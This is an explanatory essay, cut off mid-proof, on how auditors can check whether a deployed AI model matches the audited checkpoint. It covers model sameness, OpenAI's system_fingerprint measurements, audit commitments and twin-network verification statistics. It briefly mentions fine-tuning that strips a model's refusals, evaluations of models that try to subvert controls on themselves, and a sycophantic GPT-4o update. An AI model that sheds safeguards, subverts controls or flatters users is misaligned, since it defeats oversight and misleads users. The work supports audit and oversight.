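# Checking whether a deployed AI model is the audited one: lessons from verification and identification with twin networks

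## What would it mean for a deployed model to be the audited one?

An audit of an AI model is an examination by someone outside the team that built it, usually to find out whether the model is safe, fair or compliant with some rule. The auditor examines one version, and the findings hold for that version. The public later uses the model under a product name, but the company that owns the product decides which version it runs and can switch versions at any time. After a switch, the findings may no longer hold, and users usually cannot tell that anything has changed.

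Checking whether a deployed AI model is the audited one is similar to checking a signature or a face against a record on file. Engineers often do the latter with a twin network, which uses the same neural network to turn each specimen into a list of numbers and accepts the pair if the two lists are close enough. The same procedure might work for AI models, but how well it would work depends first on what we mean by "the same model", which can mean at least four things.

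A language model is a large mathematical function, and its weights are the adjustable numbers inside it. Training changes the weights, and developers save copies of them during the process; a checkpoint is one of these fixed copies. To deploy a checkpoint, a company loads it on its servers and opens an endpoint, the address to which users and their software send requests. The model runs with a serving configuration, which consists of the system prompt (standing instructions placed before every conversation), the sampling settings (which control how much chance affects the choice of each word), the reasoning mode, the numerical precision of the arithmetic, and filters that block certain requests or answers. Changing any of these can change an answer even if the weights stay the same.

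Companies also alter the weights, producing derivatives of the original model. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Quantization stores each weight with fewer digits, which makes the model cheaper to run and slightly different. Distillation trains a new model, usually a smaller one, to imitate an existing model's answers.

An auditor who has the model's weights can compare files, but one who has access only to outputs must send queries to an endpoint and read the replies, as ordinary users do. *AuthPrint* (Yao and Juarez), a method for checking image generators, assumes that even the auditor can only query the model. In its certification phase, before deployment, the provider answers the auditor's queries with the model under audit. In its verification phase, after deployment, someone has to decide whether a given output came from that same model.

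### Four grades of sameness

The strictest grade is identical weights, meaning that every number in the served file equals its counterpart in the audited file. Anyone who can compute a hash of both files can check this, because a hash is a short string that in practice changes whenever any part of the file does. If the weights are identical, everything the auditor learned about them still applies, and this is the only grade that also covers properties the auditor didn't test. It does not cover the serving configuration. An auditor who tested a model behind a filter has learned little about how the same weights behave without it.

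Two models can also compute the same function with differently arranged weights. Take a small network that turns an input x into W₂σ(W₁x), where W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights and σ is a simple operation applied to each intermediate number separately. Now shuffle the intermediate units with a permutation P, replacing W₁ by PW₁ and W₂ by W₂Pᵀ. Because σ treats every unit alike, the shuffle passes through it, and PᵀP cancels:

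W₂Pᵀσ(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀPσ(W₁x) = W₂σ(W₁x).

The files have different hashes and don't match number by number, yet every answer is the same. All findings about behaviour carry over. Findings tied to a place inside the network, such as a detector that reads the activity of unit 400, need translating first. On real hardware, however, computers round, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, which occasionally changes which word the model chooses. Running systems therefore only approximate exact equality of function.

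The third grade is similar behaviour within a tolerance. To define it, someone has to choose a set of prompts, a measure d of how far two answers differ, and a limit ε. The models f and g count as the same if the average of d(f(x), g(x)) over the prompts x is at most ε. A quantized copy of the audited checkpoint may well qualify. If the served model meets this standard, the auditor can infer that findings averaged over similar prompts, such as accuracy on a benchmark or the share of ordinary requests refused, hold approximately. The auditor can't infer the same about rare behaviour. If the served model differs from the audited one on one prompt in 10,000, a check with 500 prompts drawn at random from ordinary traffic will miss the difference about 95% of the time (0.9999 to the power 500), and safety audits are often concerned with such unusual prompts.

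Common ancestry is the loosest relation: both models descend from the same earlier checkpoint, or one descends from the other. The first three grades nest, since identical weights give the same function and the same function gives similar behaviour. Ancestry falls outside that order because related models can behave very differently. Suppose an auditor finds that a model refuses 98 of 100 requests for help with building weapons. Someone then fine-tunes it on examples in which the assistant complies, until it refuses almost none. Most of the weights have barely changed, and the model keeps its vocabulary, general knowledge and much of its style. A test for ancestry would correctly show that the new model descends from the audited one, but the auditor's finding about refusals would be false of the new model.

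This could happen in practice. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, list the removal of guardrails among the changes that a third-party host could make to a model while still offering it under the original name. Knowing a model's parent still supports some weaker inferences. The derivative probably retains most of its parent's knowledge, and a hazard found in the parent is a good reason to look for it in the derivative. But a reassuring property found in the parent may be missing from the derivative, because a short round of further training can undo it.

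### Model names as references

Ordinary software is usually easy to identify. A public catalogue of security flaws lists the affected versions of a program, and an audit of a device's firmware cites the file's hash. Ristea and Mavroudis argue that a hosted AI model has no such fixed identifier, because its name only routes a request to a service whose configuration the provider assembles when the request arrives.

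They define a stable reference using an identifier i, such as a model name; a resolution r, the mechanism that leads from the name to an actual system configuration; and a context C, which may be a period of time, a group of users, a jurisdiction or a combination of these. The reference is stable over C if r leads from i to the same configuration at every observation within C. A safety claim that rests on a stable reference is "bound". Any other safety claim is "unbound". It may be true of the system that somebody tested, but later parties cannot get from the name back to that system. On this account, "model M is safe" asserts both that some configuration passed the test and that people who use M today are using that configuration, and an auditor's report supports only the first assertion.

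The standard requires more than identical weights. Ristea and Mavroudis also include system prompts, retrieval components, tools, misuse classifiers, inference settings, serving code, hardware and routing in the configuration, as far as they may materially affect the behaviour under evaluation. A loose reading of "materially" would allow every routine server update, while a strict one would make an audit lapse within hours. The sensible reading probably depends on the finding, since a change of graphics chip matters little to a measured refusal rate, but a new system prompt may matter a lot.

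Two incidents motivate the work. In April 2025 users noticed that GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, had become unusually agreeable. OpenAI traced this to a training update that gave too much weight to short-term signs of user approval, and rolled it back within four days. The label "GPT-4o" stayed the same, so researchers who had tested the model a few days earlier could not know whether their results still applied. In late December 2025 reports emerged that Grok, the model of Elon Musk's company xAI, could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings and a coalition of US state attorneys general demanded corrective action, but it remains unclear which version had produced the images and which version xAI deployed as the remedy. Ordinary updates under a fixed name were enough to create this uncertainty in both cases, even if neither provider lied about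 which model it was serving. Users noticed the GPT-4o change because it was glaring, and a subtler one could have lasted longer.

### OpenAI's system_fingerprint field

Providers could solve the problem by labelling each response with the configuration that produced it. The most detailed such label that Ristea and Mavroudis found is system_fingerprint, a short string that OpenAI returns with responses from an older version of its API. OpenAI says the string identifies the backend configuration, and advises developers to treat a change in the string as a sign that the underlying system has changed.

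To test whether the field works as a stable reference, they collected 69,600 of these strings between 11 March and 10 May 2026, or 11,600 for each of six model names. Four of the names carry a date. These dated snapshots are supposed to be frozen, which is why researchers and auditors widely rely on them. They sent the requests in batches of 100 from one account at one internet address, all with the same prompt, the same random seed and a temperature of zero (which removes deliberate randomness from the choice of words). Only the time varied on the client's side, so any variation in the strings had to come from OpenAI's side.

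| Model name | Share of the most common string | Distinct strings |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o, snapshot of May 2024 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o, snapshot of November 2024 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o, snapshot of August 2024 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o, undated | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1, snapshot of April 2025 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1, undated | 7.2% | 223 |

Even the most consistent name, the May 2024 snapshot, returned 37 different strings, and the most common one appeared in less than a fifth of responses. An auditor who recorded the string on the day of the audit would have been unlikely to see it again on the next request, let alone a month later.

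This finding shows that the field cannot serve as a reference, but it is weaker evidence that the models changed. OpenAI does not publish what goes into the string, which may reflect only the server software or the type of chip that handled a request, and Ristea and Mavroudis counted strings without comparing the answers that came with them. They define a reference as failing only when one name leads to materially different configurations. Only OpenAI can say whether the 37 strings stand for 37 materially different systems or for one set of weights running on different machines.

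The overlaps between names suggest that the strings carry some information about the model. The undated name gpt-4o shared 121 strings with the August 2024 snapshot, which is 94% of all the strings seen for that snapshot. According to OpenAI's documentation, the undated name pointed to that snapshot at the time. The May and November 2024 snapshots shared no strings with any other name. Someone who had collected enough strings could therefore probably have told certain snapshots apart, provided that OpenAI reported the strings honestly. But OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated and has left it out of its newer interface.

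### Who requires evidence of a match

A certificate holds only if the served system is the one that was certified; otherwise, somebody has to certify again. An auditor who cannot tell whether the two match must either repeat the audit on a fixed schedule, even if nothing has changed, or treat every interaction as one with an uncertified system. Scientists who fail to replicate a published result cannot tell whether the result was wrong or the model had changed. Customers who rent an openly published model from a third-party host cannot assume that the original developer's test results apply to it. Providers also have a commercial motive to serve a different model, since a cheaper one saves money on every request. Yao and Juarez point out that a provider can plausibly deny having used a different model for any single query, and they note that companies in other industries have tuned a product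 to pass an audit and then sold something harmful.

Ristea and Mavroudis read the European Union's AI Act as assuming that an audit stays informative until someone declares a change to the system. They describe California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) as requiring developers to disclose and justify any "substantial modification". Duties of this kind rely on the provider to report changes rather than to prove that the deployed model matches the audited one. They help when providers keep good records and are candid about them, but they give an outsider no way to notice an unreported change.

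The newest American arrangement is looser still. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that oversees the rest. None of the four, as the article reports them, requires a company to show that the model it serves is the one that was assessed. An auditor could still raise the matter under the first layer, since controls on a deployed model depend on knowing which model is deployed.

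It is unclear whether auditors will do so. Reuters reported, in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that the companies agreed to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place a month later. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline to finish. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the White House announced no means of enforcement. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may audit or what independence requires. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and so has an interest in stricter rules, but the objection matters for identity checks because one auditor could satisfy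 the pledge by testing the public endpoint and another by reading documents about it.

Embedded assessors, outside experts who work within a company, are better placed to check. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Someone with such access could, in principle, look up which checkpoint the company is serving. But the announced pilots have other aims. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives six people four months to find out whether models try to subvert controls on themselves or their successors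 in training, in evaluations and in internal use.

Until recently, outsiders often tested the final checkpoint shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the gravest risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release, and many risks depend on the procedures around a model as much as on the model itself. This is a strong argument for testing earlier, but earlier testing widens the gap between what outsiders examine and what users get. A finding about a checkpoint from the middle of training may not hold for the released model, since later training can remove a fault or introduce one. Before anyone applies such a finding to the public endpoint, someone has to repeat the test on the checkpoint that the company released and then confirm that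 the endpoint serves that checkpoint.

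## How do twin networks verify a claim, and how does that differ from identifying a source?

In the early 1990s, engineers at AT&T Bell Laboratories built a twin network to check credit-card holders' signatures. Bromley, Guyon and colleagues (1994) called it "Siamese" in *Signature Verification using a "Siamese" Time Delay Neural Network* because it joins two identical sub-networks at their outputs. Many engineers now call this design a "twin network".

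### One network, used twice

The two halves share one set of weights. Suppose a customer claims to be Anna and signs her name. The network turns the new signature x₁ into an embedding G(x₁), which is a list of numbers. It then turns a signature from Anna's file, x₂, into a second embedding G(x₂). The system measures the distance between the lists,

D = ‖G(x₁) − G(x₂)‖,

which is the square root of the summed squared differences. The embeddings (0.6, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.4), for example, lie 0.2 apart. If D is no greater than a chosen threshold t, the system accepts the claim.

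Because the weights are shared, each position in one list measures the same feature as that position in the other, so the two lists can be meaningfully compared. Identical inputs always have distance zero, and swapping the inputs doesn't change the distance. The network also processes each input separately, so the system can compute the embedding of the signature on file in advance and store only that embedding, a step called enrolment.

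Bromley and colleagues collected signatures on a tablet that recorded the pen's path, including its movements just above the surface. They reduced each signature to 200 points, each with eight features, such as the pen's position and whether it was touching the tablet. They compared two embeddings using the cosine of the angle between them instead of the distance above, and trained the network to give 1 for two genuine signatures by the same person and about −1 if one of them was a forgery. To enrol a person, they summarised six of that person's signatures as an average with a spread around it. A new signature passed if it was close enough to this summary.

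A system like this can make two kinds of error. In a false match it accepts a specimen from somebody else, and in a false non-match it rejects a specimen from the right person. Their rates have different denominators:

- false-match rate = non-matching pairs with D ≤ t, divided by all non-matching pairs
- false-non-match rate = matching pairs with D > t, divided by all matching pairs

A looser threshold produces more false matches and fewer false non-matches. The equal error rate is the value of both rates at the threshold where they are equal. It is convenient for comparing systems, but an operator who is more worried about one error than the other will set a different threshold.

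The best version of the signature checker caught 80% of 424 forgeries (a false-match rate of 20%) and accepted 95.5% of 532 genuine signatures (a false-non-match rate of 4.5%). Both rates depend on who took part. Some volunteers practised their forgeries while others made little effort, so a determined forger would probably have succeeded more than a fifth of the time. Some of the honest signers were still getting used to the tablet, and when Bromley and colleagues left out everyone's first two signatures, the share of genuine signatures accepted rose to 97%.

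In 2005, Chopra, Hadsell and LeCun applied the design to faces in *Learning a Similarity Metric Discriminatively, with Application to Face Verification*. Unlike an ordinary classifier, which needs examples of every category before training starts, a twin network learns a distance that can be applied to people who were not in the training data. They tested this on 40 such people, using photographs with varied lighting and expressions and with some faces behind sunglasses or scarves. At a false-match rate of 10%, the system wrongly rejected 11% of genuine pairs, so its equal error rate lay between 10% and 11%. At a false-match rate of 5%, it wrongly rejected 19%.

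The network did much better on people in its training data. At the same 5% false-match rate, it rejected only 0.8% of new pairs of their photographs. Anyone who trains such a network on today's AI models should therefore expect some loss of accuracy on models released later, and should measure that loss on models left out of training.

### How training creates the distance

A network with random weights produces distances that mean nothing. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which is a number that measures how badly the network is doing. Hadsell, Chopra and LeCun (2006), in *Dimensionality Reduction by Learning an Invariant Mapping*, gave the version that engineers usually call the contrastive loss:

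- for a matching pair, L = ½D²
- for a non-matching pair, L = ½ max(0, m − D)²

The margin m is the distance beyond which a non-matching pair adds no loss. With m = 1, a matching pair at distance 0.2 has a loss of ½ × 0.2² = 0.02. A non-matching pair has a loss of ½ × (1 − 0.6)² = 0.08 at distance 0.6 and zero at distance 1.3.

Hadsell and colleagues compare the loss to a set of springs. Matching pairs attract each other, more strongly the farther apart they are, while non-matching pairs repel each other until they reach the margin. The repulsion is needed because a network trained only on matching pairs could bring the loss to zero by giving every input the same embedding. With the full loss, that solution would give a loss of ½ for every non-matching pair.

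The labels on the pairs determine which differences the network learns to ignore. Hadsell and colleagues showed this with images of handwritten 4s and 9s, to which they added copies shifted left or right by three or six pixels. At first they labelled images as matching if their pixels were similar, and the network sorted the images into five clusters, one for each position. When they also labelled shifted copies of an image as matching, the clusters disappeared. The same would apply to AI models. The network will learn to overlook quantization if the trainer labels a quantized copy and its original as a match, but may learn to detect quantization if the trainer labels them as different.

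### The triplet loss and the missing cut-off

Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, describe a face recognition system from Google that learned from three photographs at a time. The anchor a and the positive p show the same person, and the negative n shows someone else. The triplet loss is

L = max(0, ‖G(a) − G(p)‖² − ‖G(a) − G(n)‖² + α),

where α is again a margin, which they set to 0.2. The loss is zero once the negative is farther from the anchor than the positive is, by at least α in squared distance.

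This loss constrains only relative distances. Consider two people in a trained system:

| Anchor | Squared distance to a photo of the same person | Squared distance to a photo of someone else | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.1 | 0.5 | max(0, 0.1 − 0.5 + 0.2) = 0 |
| Ben | 1.0 | 1.4 | max(0, 1.0 − 1.4 + 0.2) = 0 |

Both triplets have zero loss, so training on them does not change the network. In both, the right person is nearer, so a system that only ranked candidates would make no mistakes. But no single cut-off works for both, because any cut-off of 1.0 or more accepts Ben's match but also Anna's non-match at 0.5, and any lower cut-off rejects Ben's match. The loss depends only on the difference between a person's two squared distances, so minimizing it trains the network to rank candidates but does not set one cut-off for everyone.

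A good cut-off may still exist. After training on at least 100 million photographs of about eight million people, Schroff and colleagues chose a cut-off using some of the labelled pairs in a standard benchmark, and classified 99.63% of the remaining pairs correctly. But the loss did not guarantee that any cut-off would work so well.

They preferred triplets because, in their view, a loss on pairs pushes all photographs of a person towards one point, while triplets let them spread out as long as photographs of other people stay farther away. They did not compare the two directly. The contrastive loss sets an absolute scale by pulling the distances between matching pairs towards zero and pushing the others beyond m, but training seldom achieves this for every pair. The scale also depends on the training pairs. *Deep metric learning using Triplet network* (2014) calls twin networks sensitive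 to calibration for this reason, and gives the example that two people may count as similar in a dataset of random objects. A network trained on models from different companies could likewise fail to distinguish two fine-tuned versions of one language model.

The remedy is to train on difficult cases. Most triplets are easy, so their loss is zero and they don't change the network. Schroff and colleagues chose negatives close to the anchor but avoided the closest ones, which could make all the embeddings collapse to a single value early in training. For AI models, the difficult negatives would be models very similar to the audited checkpoint, such as the previous snapshot or a lightly fine-tuned copy.

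Embeddings from separately trained networks are not normally comparable. In FaceNet, Schroff and colleagues needed an extra round of training to make a new network's embeddings compatible with an old one's. An auditor who stores only embeddings may therefore be unable to use them after upgrading the network. If the auditor keeps the model's original answers, the new network can process them again.

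### Verification, closed-set identification and open-set identification

The same distance can also be used to pick a source from a list. Gregory Koch, Richard Zemel and Ruslan Salakhutdinov tried this in 2015 with handwritten characters. *Siamese Neural Networks for one-shot Image Recognition* (Kricheli, 2021) explains their procedure step by step. They trained a twin network only on verification, using up to 150,000 pairs of characters labelled "same" or "different", plus distorted copies. Then they gave it characters from alphabets it had not seen. The network compared each new character with a single example of every candidate and chose the candidate with the highest similarity score.

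*The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019) reports that the twin network was wrong 8.0% of the time when choosing among 20 characters from one alphabet. People were wrong at most 4.5% of the time, and a simpler network trained to classify characters was wrong 13.5% of the time. Kricheli adds that the twin network was right about 70% of the time on handwritten digits, without any retraining. Training on verification therefore carried over reasonably well to identification. But the right answer was always among the candidates, and the network had no way to indicate that none matched.

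Biometrics researchers distinguish three tasks, which *Evaluation Methods in Face Recognition* (Phillips, Grother and Micheals, 2011) defines in detail. The gallery is the set of enrolled records.

| Task | Question | Decision rule | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Is this the person claimed? | Accept if the distance to the claimed person's record is at most t | False match; false non-match |
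| Closed-set identification | Which enrolled person is this? | Name the person with the nearest record | Misidentification: the nearest record belongs to someone else |
| Open-set identification | Is this an enrolled person and, if so, which one? | Name the person with the nearest record if it lies within t; otherwise answer "none" | For enrolled people, a wrong name or "none"; for strangers, a false alarm, meaning any name at all |

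In verification, the system compares the sample only with the claimed person's record, so it doesn't matter whether someone else's is nearer. In closed-set identification, only the order of the records by nearness to the sample matters. *The Relation between the ROC Curve and the CMC* (Bolle, Connell and colleagues, 2006) points out that, because there is no threshold, the system cannot falsely accept or reject anyone, and its only possible error is misidentification. Researchers report the share of samples for which the nearest record is the right one, and often the share for which the right record is among the nearest five or ten.

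Open-set identification names an enrolled person correctly only if their own record is both the nearest and within the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.4 and the person's own record lies at a distance of 0.3. If another record lies at 0.25, the system gives the wrong name. If the person's own record were the nearest but at 0.5, the system would answer "none". Phillips and colleagues report the share of enrolled people whom the system names correctly and the share of strangers who set off a false alarm, both of which fall when the threshold is stricter.

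Grother, Micheals and Phillips, in *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002 Performance Metrics*, treat open-set identification as the general case. They note that it becomes verification when the gallery holds only one record, and closed-set identification when everyone searched for is in the gallery and no threshold is applied.

### Why errors grow with the number of comparisons

A false-match rate that is harmless in verification can be serious in identification. Let f be the false-match rate of one comparison at a fixed threshold. A stranger avoids a false match with one record with probability 1 − f. If the comparisons are independent, the stranger avoids a false match with all N records with probability (1 − f)^N, so the chance of at least one false match is

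1 − (1 − f)^N.

For f = 0.1% and a gallery of 165 records, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.999^165, or about 15%. For 1,000 records it is 63%. To reduce the overall chance for 165 records to 0.1%, the operator would need a false-match rate of about six in a million for each comparison. That requires a much stricter threshold, which rejects more genuine samples.

Bolle and colleagues use the same reasoning for closed-set identification. A person whose record lies at distance x is identified correctly only if the other m − 1 records all lie farther away, so x acts as a threshold that varies from sample to sample. If F(x) is the false-match rate at threshold x, the chance of correct identification is (1 − F(x))^(m−1), and averaging this over all genuine distances gives the identification rate. In their experiment, the identification rates predicted this way differed from the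 measured ones by at most about two percentage points.

Independence is a rough assumption because every comparison uses the same sample. A blurred photograph may be unusually close to many records, and someone who resembles one of two enrolled sisters probably resembles the other. If every comparison has the false-match rate f, the overall chance of a false match is between f, when all the false matches occur together, and N × f, when no two occur together. In the example these limits are 0.1% and 16.5%, so the formula's 15% is close to the upper limit.

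A larger difficulty is that f is an average over people who differ. *Relating ROC and CMC Curves* (Ross, 2016) describes work by Ross and Brian DeCann, who reassigned a fixed collection of scores among imaginary people. Some became "goats", who often fail to match their own records, and others "lambs", whom strangers easily match. The reassignment changed identification accuracy but not the overall verification curve, which plots accepted matches against false matches as the threshold moves. In one example, two populations had the same verification curve, but the nearest record was correct 82% of the time in one and 55% in the other. The effect was small for faces and larger for gait, the way a person walks. Ross expects it to be more common with weaker traits like gait.

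Verification results still carry some information about identification. Phillips (1999) proved in *On Performance Statistics for Biometric Systems* that the verification curve sets a lower bound on the identification curve, although identification performance may be well above that bound. Veldhuis and Raja derived an exact relation between the two curves for each identity in *On the Relation Between ROC and CMC*, given that identity's own distributions of matching and non-matching scores. For AI models, this suggests reporting error rates for each model as well as in total.

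Identification errors also depend on how similar the candidates in the gallery are. Lake and colleagues report that another type of network had an error rate of 6.0% when the candidate characters came from one alphabet and 4.0% when they came from different alphabets, although it had somewhat more training data in the second test. A gallery of snapshots and fine-tunes of one model resembles the single alphabet, so a test on models from 20 different developers would make the method look better than it is.

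### Which task an auditor faces

For AI models, the auditor replaces signatures with measurements of a model, such as its answers to a fixed set of probes. Asking whether an endpoint is serving the audited checkpoint is verification, because the provider has made a claim about one particular model. Asking which model is behind the endpoint is identification, which is open-set in practice because the provider may be serving a private or new model that nobody has enrolled.

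The nearest match can still be too far away to pass verification. Suppose the threshold is 0.4 and the endpoint's answers lie 0.7 from the audited checkpoint, 0.9 from a second enrolled model and 1.2 from a third. Closed-set identification names the audited checkpoint, but verification rejects the match because 0.7 exceeds the threshold. This could easily happen if the provider had quietly fine-tuned the audited checkpoint, since the fine-tuned model would not be enrolled and the original would be the closest model that was.

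Verification can also accept a claim when another model fits better, as when the endpoint lies 0.35 from the audited checkpoint and 0.30 from a sibling model. Here a gallery is useful even to an auditor with only one claim to check, because it shows that the threshold is too loose to separate the two models. Phillips and colleagues describe building such comparisons into the score by subtracting the sample's average score across the gallery and dividing by the standard deviation, and they ask whether verification is still "1 to 1" after this step. The adjusted score changes whenever the gallery does, so an auditor who used it would have to keep the gallery fixed between the audit and the later check.

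An average false-match rate can badly mislead an auditor about the substitute that matters most. If a fine-tuned copy passes as its parent 16.5% of the time and never passes as any of the other 164 enrolled models, its average false-match rate over all 165 comparisons is 0.1%. But an auditor checking whether the endpoint serves the parent makes only the comparison with the parent, which the copy passes 16.5% of the time. Providers also have most reason to substitute cheap or altered relatives of the audited model, so the auditor needs a separate false-match rate for those relatives.

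The formula for repeated comparisons also applies to honest providers. If a check has a false-non-match rate of 0.1%, errors are independent, and the auditor runs it every day for a year, the chance that an honest provider fails at least once is 1 − 0.999^365, or about 31%. The errors may not be independent, since a change in the serving hardware could shift the answers for weeks. A sensible auditor would repeat a failed check before accusing the provider, and could then use identification to find out which model the provider may be running instead.

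The term "false positive" usually refers to opposite errors in biometrics and in tests for model substitution. In biometrics, a positive result is a match, so a false positive is a false match, which lets an impostor through. In a substitution test, a positive result is usually a detected difference, so a false positive is a false non-match, which wrongly flags an honest provider. A face recognition system with a 1% false-positive rate admits one impostor in 100. A substitution test with the same rate wrongly flags one honest check in 100, and that rate doesn't measure how many substitutes the test would catch.

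## How reliable is a distance threshold?

To set a threshold, an operator needs pairs already known to match or not match. Suppose five matching pairs lie 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.22 and 0.31 apart, and five non-matching pairs lie 0.25, 0.35, 0.42, 0.48 and 0.55 apart. A threshold of 0.20 rejects every non-matching pair but also two of the matching ones. A threshold of 0.40 accepts every matching pair but also two non-matching ones. A threshold of 0.30 rejects one of the five matching pairs and accepts one of the five non-matching pairs, so the equal error rate is 20%. No threshold can eliminate both kinds of error at once, because the two sets of distances overlap.

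Operators often decide what false match rate they can tolerate, say 1%, and set the threshold at the distance that 1% of non-matching pairs fall below. They then measure how many matching pairs this threshold rejects.

Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, measured same-model and different-model distances for 165 language models, without a twin network. Each model's fingerprint is its one-word answers to simple requests, such as naming a random number or a colour, repeated many times in four languages. The distance between two fingerprints runs from 0, when the answers have the same distribution, to 1, when they have nothing in common. Bruckner split each model's answers in half and compared the halves. Halves from the same model were typically 0.14 apart, and halves from different models 0.46 apart. The equal error rate was 7.3%.

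Whether a 7.3% error rate is good enough depends on how common substitution is. If 10 of 1,000 endpoints serve a substitute, an auditor using this threshold would catch about nine of them but would also flag about 72 of the 990 that serve the audited model, so nearly nine in ten flags would be wrong.

### Identities that one threshold fits badly

An overall error rate can also hide large differences between identities. Speech researchers had long given problem speakers animal names, and Doddington, Liggett and colleagues developed statistical tests for these types of speaker in *Sheep, Goats, Lambs and Wolves* (1998). Besides the goats and lambs in Ross's example, the types include sheep, who are ordinary speakers, and wolves, whose voices easily match other people's.

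They found real differences of all three kinds in telephone recordings from an American government evaluation. At a threshold that gave 1% false non-matches and 10% false matches, the most goat-like quarter of speakers accounted for three quarters of the false non-matches. They also cite an earlier result in which, at the same false-non-match rate, the false-match rate varied ninefold between random selections of speakers. A rate measured on one group can therefore be badly wrong for another.

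The animal groups are probably not distinct types. Doddington and colleagues thought it more likely that speakers vary continuously, and suspected that some differences came from people's telephones. *The Biometric Menagerie* (2012) reports that, in tests on iris images, the boundaries between the groups shifted with the recognition system's settings. Among AI models, a goat might be a model whose answers vary from one host to another, and a lamb might be one whose answers are so ordinary that many other models give similar ones. Using different probes could change which models fall into each group. If the distance is symmetric, lambs and wolves are the same models, because a model that is close to many others is close to them whether it is the model claimed or the model served.

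High-dimensional embeddings can produce such models by geometry alone. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, counted how often each of 10,000 random points was among the five nearest neighbours of the others. In three dimensions the counts were fairly even. In 100 dimensions a few points, called hubs, were among the nearest neighbours of a great many others. Hubs lie near the centre of the data. If each coordinate follows a standard normal distribution, a typical point in 100 dimensions lies about 10 from the centre and 14.1 from other points. A point 8.6 from the centre lies about 13.2 from the others. This difference of 0.9 is about as large as the usual spread of the distances from a single point, so the central point is closer to a typical point than most other points are.

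Hubs also occur in current image encoders, the networks that turn pictures into embeddings. In the least affected case that *GICDM* (2026) reports, the 1% of images that appeared most often on other images' lists of five nearest neighbours did so more than four times as often as average, and a tenth of the images appeared on no list.

False matches in real embeddings can be concentrated in a few images even at a fixed distance threshold, although Radovanović and colleagues note that hubs do not arise when a fixed distance, rather than a list of nearest neighbours, decides which points are linked. Khazem (2026), in *Identities, Not Pairs*, measured how often individual images falsely matched others and found that a larger share of the false matches came from a few images at stricter thresholds. When the average false-match rate was 1%, the standard deviation between images was 0.6 to 1.7 times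 the average. At 0.01%, it was 2 to 9 times the average.

Training can reduce such differences. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Threshold-Consistent Margin Loss for Open-World Deep Metric Learning*, give the example of a clothing shop in which a threshold that works for coats lets through many wrong T-shirts. They measured how much the effect of a threshold varied between classes, and found that among networks that were already accurate, greater accuracy tended to go with less consistency. Their remedy adds a penalty to the ordinary loss. With s as the cosine similarity of a pair (1 means the same direction) and the margins they recommend, the penalty is

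- for a matching pair with s below about 0.9, the shortfall 0.9 − s
- for a non-matching pair with s above about 0.5, the excess s − 0.5

and the network averages each over the offending pairs only. A matching pair at 0.8 thus adds 0.1 before averaging, whichever class it belongs to. This gives all classes a common scale, which the triplet loss lacks. On their largest benchmark, of photographs of plants and animals, the inconsistency fell by 54%, and the share of searches whose top result was correct rose slightly, from 83.9% to 84.8%. They warn that the method can fail when the test data differ greatly from the training data, as new AI models might.

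An auditor could instead give the audited checkpoint its own threshold, since the claim always concerns that one model. But a library of 165 other models supplies only 165 non-matching distances to the checkpoint, and these are not independent because models come in families. Bruckner's models carry 19 family labels, and 30 of the models are Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (Noonan, 2026) shows how such grouping makes an estimated cut-off less reliable. With groups of size g, the variance of the share of the population below the cut-off is 1 + (g − 1)r times what it would be with independent samples, where r measures how strongly members of a group fall on the same side of the cut-off. With nine models to a family and r = 0.3, the factor is 3.4, so 165 models would provide about as much information as 49 independent ones. Because r can change with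 the cut-off, the library's effective size can change too.

### Why 13,530 pairs are fewer than they seem

The usual way around the shortage is to pool all the pairs in the library. Bruckner's 165 models form 165 × 164 / 2 = 13,530 pairs (27,060 comparisons, because each model has two halves). The 1% threshold is the distance that 1% of these pairs fall below, roughly the 135th-smallest. It is less precise than it would be with 13,530 independent pairs, because each model belongs to 164 of them and a single hub could supply all 135 of the smallest distances.

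Khazem gives a formula for how much precision is lost when pairs are not independent. If the 13,530 pairs were independent, the standard error of an estimated false-match rate of 1% would be about 9% of that rate. If models varied as much as the most uneven images in Khazem's measurements, it would be about 28%, the same as with about 1,240 independent pairs.

The opposite case, in which a hub is missing from the library, leads to Khazem's main theorem. Let m be the number of models in the library. A trial adds two more, the model served and the reference. Assume that they are different models and that all m + 2 come from one population in such a way that any order is equally likely, a condition called exchangeability. Now suppose exactly one of them is a hub that comes within some small distance c of a fraction ρ of the population. The proof takes three steps:

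1. The hub is one of the two trial models with probability 2/(m + 2).
2. In that case the library contains no hub, so the operator sets the same threshold as in a population without hubs. Let q be the probability that this threshold is at least c.
3. If it is, the hub passes with probability at least ρ.

The false-match rate is therefore at least 2ρq/(m + 2). If the operator wants to guarantee a rate of at most α, then

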